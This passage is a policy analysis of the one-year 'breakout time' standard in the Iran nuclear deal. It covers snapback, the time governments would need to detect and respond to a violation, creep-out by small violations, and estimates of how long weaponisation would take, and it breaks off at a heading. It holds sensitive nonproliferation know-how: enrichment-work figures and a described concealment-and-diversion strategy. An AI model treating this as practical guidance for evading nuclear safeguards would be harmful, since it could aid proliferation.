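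The proposal for a one-year breakout time seems to have come from Gary Samore, who had recently stepped down as Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace its first prominent mention to a January 2014 interview in which Samore said a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October 2014 Kerry was calling a year the minimum, and in early 2015 the British Foreign Secretary, Philip Hammond, called it the "key red line" of the talks.

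### Why enrichment was the step to slow

Enrichment plants are large and hard to hide, and inspectors already visit the declared ones. The National Interest's *Iran Talks* (2014) argued that Iran might develop a bomb or a missile in secret, so enrichment was the only part of a breakout that outsiders could reliably monitor. The former official in Defense One called the production of material the "long pole in the tent", meaning the step that delays all the others. The material is also easy to count. Nephew, writing for Brookings, valued breakout time because it was "usefully quantitative" and allowed quick comparisons between possible deals.

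The defenders knew that the measure was a simplification. Nephew doubted that Iran would be "mad enough" to risk military strikes for one weapon, since a state with a single crude device invites attack and cannot retaliate if the attack succeeds. In July 2015, Kerry asked what country would decide to make only one bomb (The Iran Primer, *Kerry Explains the Deal at CFR*). Goldenberg (2015), in *The Key to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*, thought Iran would want six to eight weapons and that the deal would put it a couple of years away from having them. On this view, the one-year figure was cautious because a real dash would take longer.

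Kerry claimed that Iran would need another year or two to design and build the bomb after it had the material. This claim is weaker because, if bomb design is easy to hide, which is the reason for watching enrichment, Iran could do much of that work before it began to dash.

### Why a year instead of two months

François Nicoullaud, a former French diplomat, asked why other governments would need more than a month or two to respond, and why they would succeed in six months if they could not in two. Even Kerry said that two months was "more than we need" and described the rest as a cushion.

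Einhorn argued that governments would try other measures before using force. They would go to the IAEA's board and the Security Council, then impose new sanctions, all of which could take many months. The legitimacy of a later military strike would also depend on their having visibly exhausted these alternatives. In *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, a February 2015 Brookings article, Einhorn judged that a year was more than enough for this. Kerry likewise described a sequence of more sanctions, then ultimatums, then possibly force. With only two months, governments would have had to attack almost at once or let Iran complete its breakout.

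*Iran Talks* added that a longer breakout time would allow slower, more persuasive diplomacy with allies. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States forced other governments to take sides quickly and ended up with a small coalition, whose members began to leave as the war became bloodier. A broad coalition would also make Iran more afraid of a second attack if it tried to rebuild.

The defenders may not have expected sanctions to work within the year. In April 2014 testimony published by Iran Watch, Kerry told the Senate that sanctions were "not going to be what make the difference" once Iran was openly breaking out, and that the United States would probably respond immediately. Chin and Lincy concluded that a one-year target necessarily relied on the threat of military force. Einhorn's argument is consistent with this, because it requires only that governments have tried sanctions,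 whether or not they succeed. But in that case the main benefit of the extra ten months is greater support for a military strike, and the chance to avoid one is secondary.

### Deterring Iran from starting

Defenders hoped a one-year breakout time would deter Iran from attempting a breakout at all. Goldenberg pointed out that Iran had been within a year of a bomb's worth of material since the start of Obama's presidency and had never tried to produce it. On this account, Iran held back because the last steps to 90 percent enrichment are conspicuous, could not have passed as civilian work, and would have opened a "window of vulnerability" in which Israel or the United States could strike. Iran had been narrowing that window by adding centrifuges, building up its stock of enriched uranium and putting plants where bombs could not easily reach them. A good agreement would widen it again until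 no Iranian leader would take the risk.

Einhorn added that Iran could never be sure how much of the year it would have before other governments acted. They might negotiate for months, or they might bomb soon after they detected the breakout. They therefore did not need to agree on a plan in advance to deter Iran, as long as Iran had to allow for an early attack.

Iran's record is better evidence for the general idea than for the one-year figure. Iran did not break out even when it could have done so in two or three months, so either that much shorter window was enough to deter it or it did not want a bomb at the time. Einhorn accepted that there was "no definite answer" to how long breakout time should be. A shorter time would be enough if detection was likely to be early and punishment severe.

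Einhorn therefore discussed at length how to make the threat believable. He proposed that the Security Council declare in advance that it would meet urgently if Iran broke out, that the President say publicly that he would use force if diplomacy failed, and that Congress consider authorising force beforehand. Some allies doubted American resolve because the administration had failed to win congressional support for striking Syria over its use of chemical weapons. Einhorn thought Congress would be more willing to stop an imminent Iranian bomb than it had been to punish Syria after the fact. But he warned that asking Congress for advance authority and failing to get it would be the worst outcome for deterrence.

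### One number for trading limits

A single target also helped negotiators trade off centrifuges against stockpile, as Kemp had described. Einhorn listed some combinations of the two that Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, had calculated with help from the University of Virginia.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Hexafluoride at nearly 20% | Hexafluoride at 3.5% | Breakout time |
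|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 100 kg | 1,000 kg | About 6 months |
| 6,000 | None | 1,500 kg | About 6 months |
| 2,000 | None | 1,500 kg | 12–14 months |
| 6,000 | None | 500 kg, then natural uranium | 12 months |

Negotiators could roughly double the breakout time in the second row by removing two-thirds of the centrifuges or two-thirds of the uranium. Iran cared a lot about its centrifuges, and the final deal resembled the last row. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015) of 6 April, Moniz called the one-year breakout time an "absolute, unshakeable requirement" but said that the uranium stock and the number of centrifuges could shift a little. He added that Iranian officials tended to mention the 5,000 centrifuges that would keep spinning and leave out the cut in the stock. Each side could stress the part of the deal its own public would like.

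The one-year target also gave the six powers a common standard. According to an American official quoted in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks* (2015), each power kept its own model of breakout private, but the powers got "remarkably similar results" when they tested the same proposals. If they conceded something in one part of the deal, they had to offset it in another. The models may have shared mistaken assumptions, but the powers could still use them to judge these trade-offs if the models ranked the proposals in the same order.

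Einhorn also thought limits tight enough for a long breakout time would leave Iran with a usable civilian programme. By his rough estimate, about 3,500 IR-1 centrifuges could fuel a 20-megawatt research reactor from natural uranium, and 700 could do it from uranium already enriched to 3.5 percent. Iran's one large power reactor, at Bushehr, ran on Russian fuel. Iran could therefore not easily claim that it needed a short breakout time to run its reactors.

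### Snapback

Even a year may be too short if governments spend most of it arguing. Action time is the time they need after detection to decide on a response and make it work. The agreement tried to shorten this time through snapback, a procedure for restoring the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted.

Normally a member of the Security Council would have to propose new sanctions, and any of the five permanent members could veto them. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains that under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the Council would instead vote on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If a permanent member vetoed it, or if it received too few votes, the sanctions would return. Russia could no longer protect Iran with a veto, and the United States could use its own veto to bring the sanctions back.

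The steps below come from the text of the agreement, published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2015). The Joint Commission was made up of all the parties, including Iran.

| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Joint Commission considers a complaint | 15 days | 15 days |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board, or both in parallel consider it | 15 days | 30 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 35 days |
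| The complaining state notifies the Security Council, which votes on continuing the relief | 30 days | 65 days |

To take the last step, the complaining state had to judge that the problem amounted to "significant non-performance" of the agreement. If no Council member proposed a resolution within ten days of the notification, the Council's president had to do so. If the Council did not adopt one within thirty days of the notification, six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force. One party could carry the process through alone, whereas Obama had said in April 2015 that he expected a majority of the countries involved would have to agree. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the last step in 2025, and the old resolutions returned on 28 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*.

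The timetable for restoring UN sanctions helps show why the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time. The full procedure would have taken 65 days, slightly longer than Iran's breakout time before the deal, so Iran could have had enough material for a bomb before the sanctions returned. With a one-year breakout time, about ten months would have remained. The United States could restore its own sanctions sooner.

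Snapback had weaknesses even as written. The parties could agree to extend the early stages, and in January 2020 they did so without setting a new deadline. The restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. More seriously, Iran had stated that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. A government that used snapback therefore risked ending the limits it wanted to enforce, which made snapback better suited to an open dash for a bomb than to a small violation. When a reporter asked whether one violation would end the deal, Moniz replied that governments would have to judge how severe it was.

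The procedure also sped up only the legal decision. Sanctions still had to hurt Iran's economy enough to change its leaders' minds, and the agreement could not set a deadline for that.

### The objection that the year was temporary

Critics of the deal complained most about what would happen when its limits expired. The limits on centrifuges would begin to ease in 2025, and the cap on enriched uranium would end in 2030. In Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, Nephew accepted that breakout time for uranium would probably shrink after that, though the plutonium route would stay closed for longer. In early 2014 the United States had wanted the agreement to last about 20 years, and Iran had wanted five or fewer.

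Obama told the American broadcaster NPR that a "more relevant fear" was that Iran would have advanced centrifuges in years 13 to 15 of the plan, and that by then breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). BTPM (2015) reported that Republicans including John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, cited the remark as a sign of the plan's weakness.

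The State Department said the same day that Obama had been misunderstood. Its acting spokesperson, Marie Harf, said that he had been describing a world without a deal, although the words were "a little muddled". The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back 'near-zero' Iran breakout time comment* (2015) questioned this explanation because the administration believed that Iran was already two to three months from breakout without a deal. The transcript also counts against Harf's reading. Obama went on to say that breakout times might be much shorter in years 13 and 14 but that "we have much better ideas" by then about Iran's programme, and he could only have meant knowledge gained under the deal. Josh Earnest, the President's press secretary, gave a different explanation in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest* (2015) of 7 April, saying that the one-year breakout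 time would last for at least ten years and that the parties had yet to negotiate what came afterwards.

After reaching a final agreement, officials said breakout time would decline gradually. Kerry said in July that it would never reach zero and would always be around a month or two, "because it just takes that long to enrich". In August, President Obama told NPR that it would return to roughly its current level, "a matter of months" (GBH, *Obama*, 2015).

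Enrichment arithmetic gives little support to Kerry's minimum. A plant large enough to fuel one big power reactor can do roughly 100,000 SWU a year. Making a significant quantity from 3.67 percent uranium takes 1,460 SWU, which such a plant could do in about five days, plus any time needed to rearrange the machines. Breakout time would stay at a month or two only if Iran chose to keep its plants small after the limits expired. Obama's original remark was closer to what the deal would eventually allow than the statements that replaced it.

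The defenders' better reply was to compare the deal with the alternative. Iran already had a breakout time of a few months, and Kerry argued that if Congress rejected the agreement, "year 15 or year 20 comes tomorrow". Obama asked why it was a bad deal to have a one-year breakout time for 15 years and then return to the starting point. Iran might become less hostile in that time, but he insisted that the case for the deal did not depend on that. Some inspections would continue, and a future president would know more about Iran's programme and have the same options.

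This is a strong answer to anyone who preferred no deal, but a less convincing description of year 15. Iran would by then have better centrifuges and years of income from trade. Einhorn had acknowledged the worry that Iran would bide its time until sanctions were gone and "harder to re-impose". Snapback, the fastest route to UN sanctions, would expire in October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect. The limits on centrifuges were due to ease at about the same time, so governments would also begin to have less warning.

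### What the case assumes

The argument works only if other governments notice a violation soon after it begins, because each week before detection leaves one less for a response. Kerry (2015) assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that if Iran cheated, "we will know it quickly". The claim was reasonable for the declared plants, where, as Nephew noted, inspectors could hardly miss 13,000 extra centrifuges, but quick detection at secret plants depended on how well the new inspection rules worked.

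Somebody must also be willing to act. Obama said that a future president's option to take action would be "undiminished", but the agreement could not make a president use it. A breakout estimate does not measure this willingness.

Estimating breakout time requires current data, much of which comes from inspectors. In January 2020, after Iran announced that it would no longer observe the deal's limits on enrichment, the former official in Defense One wrote that nobody speculating in public knew the new breakout time. A better estimate would have to wait for the IAEA's next quarterly report. If Iran expelled the inspectors, other governments would have a clear warning but would find it much harder to estimate how much time they had left.

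## The case that a year of warning does not secure a response

The case for a one-year breakout time assumes that governments will act once they see a violation. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, questioned this kind of assumption more than fifty years before the Iran deal. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government from cheating unless it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The American debate at the time was mostly about how to detect violations, such as secret tests under a proposed nuclear test ban. In a Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection—What?* (1961), Iklé wrote that he thought a violator would also plan for the response, and would go ahead if it expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

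### What a violator has to fear

Iklé considered four possible consequences: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. Roberts (2001) summarises his judgement of each in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one and would be hard to keep up. The injured country might not want to endanger its long-term policies to punish something already done.

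If a country violated a test ban, the obvious way for the injured country to restore the earlier situation was to resume testing. The cheat would then be no worse off than without a ban, and better off if nobody noticed or reacted. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He expected more from punitive measures, in which the injured country took the violation as proof of hostile intent and built up its forces until the violator was worse off than before. But a democracy would then have to make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. He expected many people to resist this because they feared nuclear war. The public would also have to see the evidence as impartial.

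In Iklé's classification, snapback was mostly restorative. It would bring back the UN sanctions that Iran had lived under before, but Iran would keep whatever it had earned in the meantime. In Brookings' *Debating the Iran nuclear deal* (August 2015), Einhorn reported the critics' complaint that nobody could recover the roughly $100 billion in frozen oil revenue that the deal would release. The US Treasury thought that Iran already owed about half of it. Iran would also have lost something, because it would first have given up most of its enriched uranium and would have had to make it again.

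Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held after forty years. Governments had more tools by then. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many of which had their own inspectors or commissions, and all five permanent members of the Security Council belonged to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The worst violators were now smaller states, so the United States could consider using force without risking nuclear war with a superpower.

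Roberts found few cases in which other governments had restored compliance without a change of regime. When many countries belong to an agreement, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and the rest have little reason to help enforce it. After the Gulf War, the Security Council at first agreed unanimously that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, but some members came to care more about resuming the oil trade. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action. Allies also doubted American evidence, partly because the United States had failed to substantiate some earlier accusations. Roberts concluded that the problem had hardly changed since 1961, although its context had changed fundamentally.

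One of the clearest illustrations of Iklé's argument is the Soviet Union's violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In the 1980s it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that was almost impossible to hide. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, note that when Americans signed the treaty, they thought such a radar very unlikely because they were nearly certain to detect it. The Soviet leaders built it anyway because they expected a response they could tolerate. The United States demanded its removal for more than six years and succeeded only after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power.

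That was the only one of their four cases in which the violator returned to compliance peacefully. In the other three, Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea, the violator generally cared more about its weapons than other governments cared about stopping it. The study cannot show how often agreements deter cheating, as its authors acknowledge, because they chose only cases in which somebody cheated. It does show that a violator may go ahead even when it expects to be detected.

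### From a warning to a sanction

In 2015 Michael Hayden (a former director of the CIA), Heinonen (the former IAEA official) and Ray Takeyh (an Iran specialist) applied a similar argument to the one-year target in the Washington Post. Their article, which the Bahraini research centre Derasat republished as *The Iran Time Bomb*, described what would have to happen between the first sign of a violation and an effective response.

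| Stage | What has to happen | Time the authors allow |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence | Several agencies, the Energy Department and the national laboratories check the evidence before the Director of National Intelligence takes it to the President | Possibly months |
| The IAEA | Washington shares what it can without exposing its sources, and inspectors negotiate with Iran over access | Possibly months |
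| The Security Council | The United States persuades the other members, including Russia and China, that Iran is cheating and that they must act | At least a few more months |
| Sanctions | New sanctions hurt Iran's economy enough to change its policy | Not stated |

They gave no total, but if the first three stages took three months each, nine of the twelve months would be gone before any new sanctions began. A discovery by the IAEA would not save much time, because the United States would still want to check the finding itself. The authors expected Iran to prolong the second stage by questioning the evidence and then offering partial access while holding back important data and people. Sanctions would also work more slowly than before, because the deal would by then have restored trade and investment.

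Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist whom Chin and Lincy quote, was even more doubtful about the last stage. He wrote that if Iran felt threatened enough to break an agreement openly at an inspected plant, no financial sanctions would change its course. He thought it "illusory" to expect them to do so within a year.

The final agreement, reached some months after the Post article, shortened two of these stages. It allowed at most 24 days for a dispute over access to a suspect site, and its snapback procedure, which took about 65 days, removed the need to win over Russia and China. But an agreement with Iran could not make American agencies reach a conclusion sooner or make sanctions work faster.

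#### Whether the United States would use force

The Post article accepts that the United States could attack without UN approval or waiting for sanctions to work, but its authors doubted that it would. They wrote that the United States had made arms control agreements with a range of adversaries since the invention of nuclear weapons and had "never used force in response to violations".

Iraq is the obvious counterexample to this claim. The United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998 for obstructing inspectors and led an invasion in 2003 on the grounds that it had failed to disarm. The claim is defensible only in the narrow sense that Iraq's obligations came from Security Council resolutions after a lost war, whereas Iran negotiated its own. That difference is weak evidence of whether a president would attack a weaker country over a suspected weapons programme, and two presidents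 had done so. American bombers also struck Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, although the United States had left the agreement by then.

The Iraqi cases are still poor evidence that force would come in time and achieve what governments wanted. The 1998 bombing came more than seven years after the ceasefire that required Iraq to disarm, and Koch and colleagues judge it counterproductive. The 2003 invasion settled whether Iraq had complied, but most UN members opposed it, and Koch and colleagues say it came at "an enormous price".

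### Creep-out as a strategy

Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh added that Iranian cheating would always be "incremental and never egregious". They expected occasional reports of uranium enriched too far or of an undeclared installation, but no single event that would provoke a crisis.

Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, former Secretaries of State, made the same prediction in the Wall Street Journal in April 2015. They thought a breakout would probably happen through "the gradual accumulation of ambiguous evasions", with each report of a violation leading to debate about how much it mattered or calls for new talks with Iran. They asked who would bear the burden of proof if the evidence was imperfect. They said this had already happened under the interim agreement, when governments noticed suspect work on Iran's heavy-water reactor but played it down to keep the negotiations friendly. They also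 pointed out that Iran could break the agreement by executive decision, while restoring the most effective sanctions would take many governments acting together. A failed attempt to restore sanctions might isolate the United States instead of Iran.

Kissinger and Shultz blamed part of the problem on breakout time itself. Negotiators had earlier asked whether Iran's capacity was compatible with a plausible civilian programme. The one-year standard replaced that test, and Kissinger and Shultz thought its criteria were so vague that verification would become more political. The final text met much of this objection by setting limits in centrifuges and kilograms, which inspectors can measure, but governments would still have to decide how serious a breach was.

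Creep-out can happen in the open. In Iklé's terms, the violator circumvents the reaction by keeping each step too small to be worth the trouble of a response. Gary Gambill described one way to do this in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). A cap on enriched uranium works only if Iran keeps exporting or converting what its plants produce. Iran could claim that a conversion plant had broken down or that a shipment was late while its stock grew. It could also openly withhold the uranium to extract concessions, assuming that nobody starts a war over inaction. Gambill therefore preferred a low limit on centrifuges, because Iran would have to install more of them to shorten its breakout time and could not pass that off as an accident.

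Iran's permitted centrifuges could make about 100 kg of 3.67 percent enriched uranium a month, so three months of missed shipments would raise its stock from 203 kg to about 500 kg. By the simple calculation used earlier, its breakout time would fall from 9.9 months to 6.9 months. Inspectors would know about all of this uranium, but other governments would still have to decide whether a late shipment justified provoking a crisis.

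A dispute over the interim agreement gave a mild example. In his March 2015 fact sheet for the Washington Institute, Heinonen wrote that Iran should have kept its stock of 3.5 percent hexafluoride below 7.5 tonnes since November 2013, and that no IAEA report since then had shown it that low. He saw this as a case of creep-out. Nephew, writing for Brookings, acknowledged that Iran had exceeded the cap of 7,650 kg at various times but said its stock was back under the cap by each deadline. They could both be right if the IAEA's reports fell between the deadlines. In that case they disagreed about whether the cap applied all the time, the sort of argument Kissinger and Shultz expected.

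In a 2015 paper for the Washington Institute, Michael Eisenstadt judged that creep-out suited Iran's habits. Its nuclear programme had advanced slowly for almost thirty years. Over the previous two decades, Iran had crossed at least half a dozen American and Israeli red lines, often without a meaningful response. The United States had also refrained from military retaliation for attacks in which Iran had a part, such as the 1983 bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut. Eisenstadt warned that Iran could also discourage a response by signing oil contracts on generous terms, which would give its customers a reason to oppose new sanctions.

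The same record contains some evidence for deterrence. Eisenstadt notes that Iran suspended its organised work on weapon design in 2003, when American troops had just invaded two of its neighbours, presumably to avoid giving the United States a reason to attack. A government that advances in small steps probably does so because it fears the response to a large one. The threat of force may therefore have worked well against a dash for the bomb but done little to stop the smaller steps that would make a later dash faster.

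### A time budget

Heinonen's fact sheet gives figures for some of these delays. He divided breakout time into detection time, which runs from the start of a violation to its confirmed discovery, and action time. If the two together take longer than the breakout time, the response comes too late.

If Iran did not hide a violation, Heinonen expected inspectors to notice it within two weeks at worst. The IAEA's board would need another one or two weeks to act, for example by referring Iran to the Security Council. He thought this left a reasonable amount of time. A concealed violation would take much longer to confirm because the IAEA would rely on environmental samples, which can contain traces of uranium enriched beyond the declared level. The first results would take at least two months. If they looked suspicious, inspectors would need at least another month to collect and analyse more samples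 and hear Iran's explanation.

The table subtracts these delays from three breakout times, allowing two weeks for the board in each case. The columns for UN sanctions also subtract the 65 days of the full snapback procedure. Iran's breakout time before the negotiations was roughly two months.

| Breakout time | Open violation: time left after the board acts | Open violation: time left after UN sanctions return | Concealed violation: time left after the board acts | Concealed violation: time left after UN sanctions return |
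|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months | 8½ months | 6½ months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 5 months | 4½ months | 2½ months |
| 2 months | 1 month | None | None | None |

Heinonen wrote that a concealed violation would leave "only three or four months to act". That is about right for the seven to eight months of breakout time he expected from the deal, but a full year would leave more than eight months to act. His warning about response time therefore depends heavily on his estimate of breakout time, and the April framework removed much of the reason for that estimate.

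The figures for concealed violations are too pessimistic in one way, because they are calculated as if Iran could enrich at full speed for three months without anyone being sure of it. A twelve-month breakout requires Iran to use all its permitted centrifuges and bring others out of storage, which inspectors at the declared plants would soon see. If Iran enriched slowly enough to avoid notice, three months of work would shorten the remaining breakout time by less than three months. This argument does not cover secret plants.

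The table is too optimistic in other ways. It leaves out the months that American agencies might spend checking the evidence, and Heinonen warned that honest disagreement over what the agreement meant could add many more months. It also assumes that Iran starts from the full breakout time. If Iran had already kept three months of uranium production, other governments would have about three months less than the table shows.

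### Whether governments could move faster

The timetable in the Post article adds up the delays as if each stage had to finish before the next began. The United States could consult its allies and move forces while its laboratories were still checking the evidence. If the three hypothetical three-month stages ran at once, they would take three months instead of nine. The real figure would be between the two, since members of the Security Council would want to see the evidence before they committed themselves.

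Einhorn argued in the August essay for Brookings that the United States did not have to wait for the IAEA to confirm a violation. If it had reliable intelligence that it could share, it could go straight to the Security Council, and if the threat was urgent it could act alone. It could restore its own sanctions within days and bar foreign banks that ignored them from the American financial system. He admitted that businesses and governments might be reluctant to cooperate once they had a stake in trade with Iran. The coalition would be easier to rebuild with strong evidence of a major violation than with weak evidence or a minor breach. His argument is therefore much stronger for an open dash than for creep-out.

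Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), an op-ed by an organisation that works to prevent wars, went further, arguing that making bomb material would take so much enrichment that Iran could only do it brazenly, and that American aircraft could strike within days, with or without international approval. But it concluded from this that there was "little practical difference between six, 12 or 24 months of breakout time". If the United States would attack within days, it hardly needs a year of warning. Einhorn avoids this difficulty by using the extra months to try diplomacy and sanctions first, but his argument then depends on the slow institutions that the critics describe, at least until a president gives up on them.

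The slower governments are to respond, the longer the breakout time an agreement should aim for. This follows from a report for CNAS, a Washington research group, in which Colin Kahl defined a "breakout capability" as the point at which Iran could make bomb material so quickly or secretly that other governments could not detect it and respond in time. The critics' timetable is a good argument that a year might not be enough, but it is not a reason to prefer two months.

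Gambill did offer such a reason. He thought Iran would be unlikely to change its mind once it had started to break out, so deterring it beforehand was what mattered. A short breakout time might do that better, because Iran would expect an immediate attack, whereas a long one would lead it to expect months of discussion and offers of concessions. This works only if Iran believes that a president with a few weeks to decide would attack. But the president might do nothing, especially if the evidence was still uncertain, and Iran would know that.

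Gambill's argument does point to a weakness in the time budget, which treats action time as fixed. Governments that have longer to decide may take longer, particularly if each month of talks seems preferable to a confrontation, and so use up part of any extra breakout time. In his February 2015 article for Brookings, Einhorn's remedy was to prepare economic and military plans with allies and Congress in advance. Koch and colleagues similarly recommend deciding beforehand which violations are likely and how to respond, although they note that a government may not want to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat.

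Such plans would matter most for small breaches, where full snapback would look disproportionate. In August Einhorn urged the administration to prepare its partners for restoring sanctions "in whole or in part", and to answer even minor violations firmly from the start. Governments could agree more easily on a partial penalty for a late uranium shipment than on the return of every UN sanction, and Iran would have more reason to believe they would impose it.

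## The case that breakout time measures the wrong thing

Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh doubted that governments would make good use of a year's warning, but they accepted breakout time as the way to measure it. Other critics rejected the measure. Some supported a deal and thought the number made Iran look closer to a bomb than it was, while others opposed the deal and thought that relying on the number made the deal's weak points harder to see.

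### One bomb's worth

Breakout time ends when a state has material for one weapon, and few analysts thought Iran would want only one. In the Arms Control Association's 2020 paper, Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson argued that a single bomb of an untested design is not an effective deterrent. In Slate's *The Trouble With "Breakout Capacity"* (2014), Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, and the writer Robert Wright pointed out that eight of the nine nuclear-armed states openly tested a weapon before deploying any. The ninth, Israel, seems to have tested secretly. A test uses up the first bomb, so the state has to make another.

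Gary Gambill, who opposed the deal, made the same point in his article for FPRI. A country that tested its only bomb would reveal its intentions without gaining a deterrent. It also could not count on the first test working, and North Korea had two failures in a row. Gambill thought even three bombs' worth of uranium would be a gamble for Iran. He therefore distinguished "nominal" breakout time, the usual figure, from "effective" breakout time, which is how long a state needs to make enough uranium to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon.

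Under the JCPOA's limits, Iran would have needed far longer to enrich enough uranium for several bombs than for one. By the simple calculation, its 5,060 centrifuges and permitted stock would have yielded one significant quantity in 9.9 months, two in about 22 months and five in nearly five years. The stock would have helped only with the first bomb, and the rest would have had to start from natural uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Timetable* (2020), published after Iran had exceeded the limits, also showed a large gap, with at least 2.3 months for one bomb and at least 3.5 years for five.

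The objection fails once a state has a large stock of highly enriched uranium, because it can then enrich enough for several bombs soon after it has enough for the first. Going from 60 to 90 percent takes only 62 SWU per significant quantity, so even the 5,060 centrifuges allowed under the JCPOA could produce five significant quantities in about three weeks. By December 2024, Iran had a large number of better centrifuges, and the Wisconsin Project (2024) estimated that it could enrich enough uranium for five bombs in less than a week.

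### How long weaponisation takes

Breakout time also leaves out weaponisation, and estimates of how long that would take Iran run from three weeks to three years. Hui Zhang gives the shortest estimate in *Lessons from China*, based on how quickly China finished its first bomb once it had the uranium. The longest comes from an American intelligence assessment that four people described to Lillis and Cohen (2025) for *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*. According to that assessment, Iran was up to three years from being able to produce a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choice.

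Much of this spread comes from what each estimate counts. Zhang's estimate starts when the uranium is ready and assumes that every other part of the bomb is ready too. In *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Burkhard (2025) objected that no serious student of Iran's programme believes it has reached that point. China also had extensive Soviet help and could work without interruption. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a crude device that no missile could carry would take about six months from the decision to build it. Albright's *Going for the Bomb* estimates two years for a full production complex able to turn out several missile warheads a year.

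Official American estimates vary for similar reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), intelligence agencies estimated when the JCPOA talks ended that weaponisation would take one year, and a State Department official gave about the same figure in April 2022. Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months", but did not explain his assumptions. One possible reason for a shorter estimate is a cruder design. *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes* (Sanger and Barnes, 2025) reported that an Iranian team was exploring an older type of weapon, too large for a ballistic missile, that might take only a few months to build.

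| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | From finished uranium to a first bomb, with all other parts ready | 3–5 weeks |
| Albright and Burkhard | From the decision to a crude device | About 6 months |
| Crisis Group, 2015 | From finished uranium to a missile warhead | 6–18 months |
| US officials, 2015 and 2022 | All steps except making the uranium | About 1 year |
| Albright | From the decision to a production line for missile warheads | 2 years |
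| US assessment, June 2025 | From the decision to a weapon delivered to a chosen target | Up to 3 years |

Most estimates for a crude device fall between a few months and a year, so they agree more closely than the full range suggests. Zhang's estimate is short because it leaves out most of the work.

### Time to a bomb and time to react

A state can work on the bomb while its centrifuges are running. The 2015 American estimate assumed that Iran would do so, and therefore put the whole project, including the uranium, at about a year. This contradicts Kerry's claim that Iran would need another year or two after it had the material. It also suggests that the JCPOA did little to delay a first bomb, because the deal lengthened the time needed for the uranium from about two months to about a year, and the rest of the work already took about a year.

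This is a serious objection if breakout time is supposed to measure how far a country is from a bomb. The best reply is that breakout time measures how much warning other governments would have. Davenport and Masterson themselves accepted the defenders' point that a state could hide weaponisation more easily than enrichment. In January 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group, judged that Iran could do much of the weaponisation work in "utmost secrecy" at existing or converted military sites. Albright later described how Iran might exploit this by finishing most of the bomb first and diverting its uranium only two months before completion, perhaps delaying discovery by a few more weeks with a false report of a fire or accident. Other governments might then have less than two months to respond.

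The table compares the whole project with the part that outsiders would see if Iran used this method. It assumes that inspectors notice at once when Iran starts making weapons-grade uranium, but nobody detects the earlier work on the bomb. It allows two months for turning the finished uranium into metal and assembling the weapon, which Albright and Burkhard estimate would take at least six to ten weeks. The remaining bomb work takes ten months in the first two rows, to match the American estimate of a year, and four months in the last row, to match Albright and Burkhard's estimate.

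| | Making the uranium | Whole project | Visible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 2 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Under the JCPOA | 12 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| Early 2025 | 1 week | 6 months | About 2 months |

The JCPOA added only two months to the whole weapons project but ten months to enrichment, the visible part. A negotiator who wanted early warning therefore had good reason to limit enrichment, even though weaponisation might take just as long.

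The calculation assumes that the bomb work stays secret, which is pessimistic. Albright and Burkhard thought Iran would risk exposure as soon as it decided to build a weapon, because Israel was "uncannily aware" of such activities. But the calculation is optimistic about the last two months, when Iran would already have moved the uranium out of its known plants and governments might not know where to find it.

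Once enrichment takes only a week, weaponisation accounts for almost all the time left before Iran has a bomb, though it is hard to monitor. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington group opposed to the JCPOA, argued that the United States and its allies had to stop Iran's weaponisation work before a breakout began, or Iran might surprise them with a nuclear test. Supporters of the deal had earlier criticised the breakout figure for leaving out weaponisation, and opponents now also wanted to watch that step.

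### Capacity and intent

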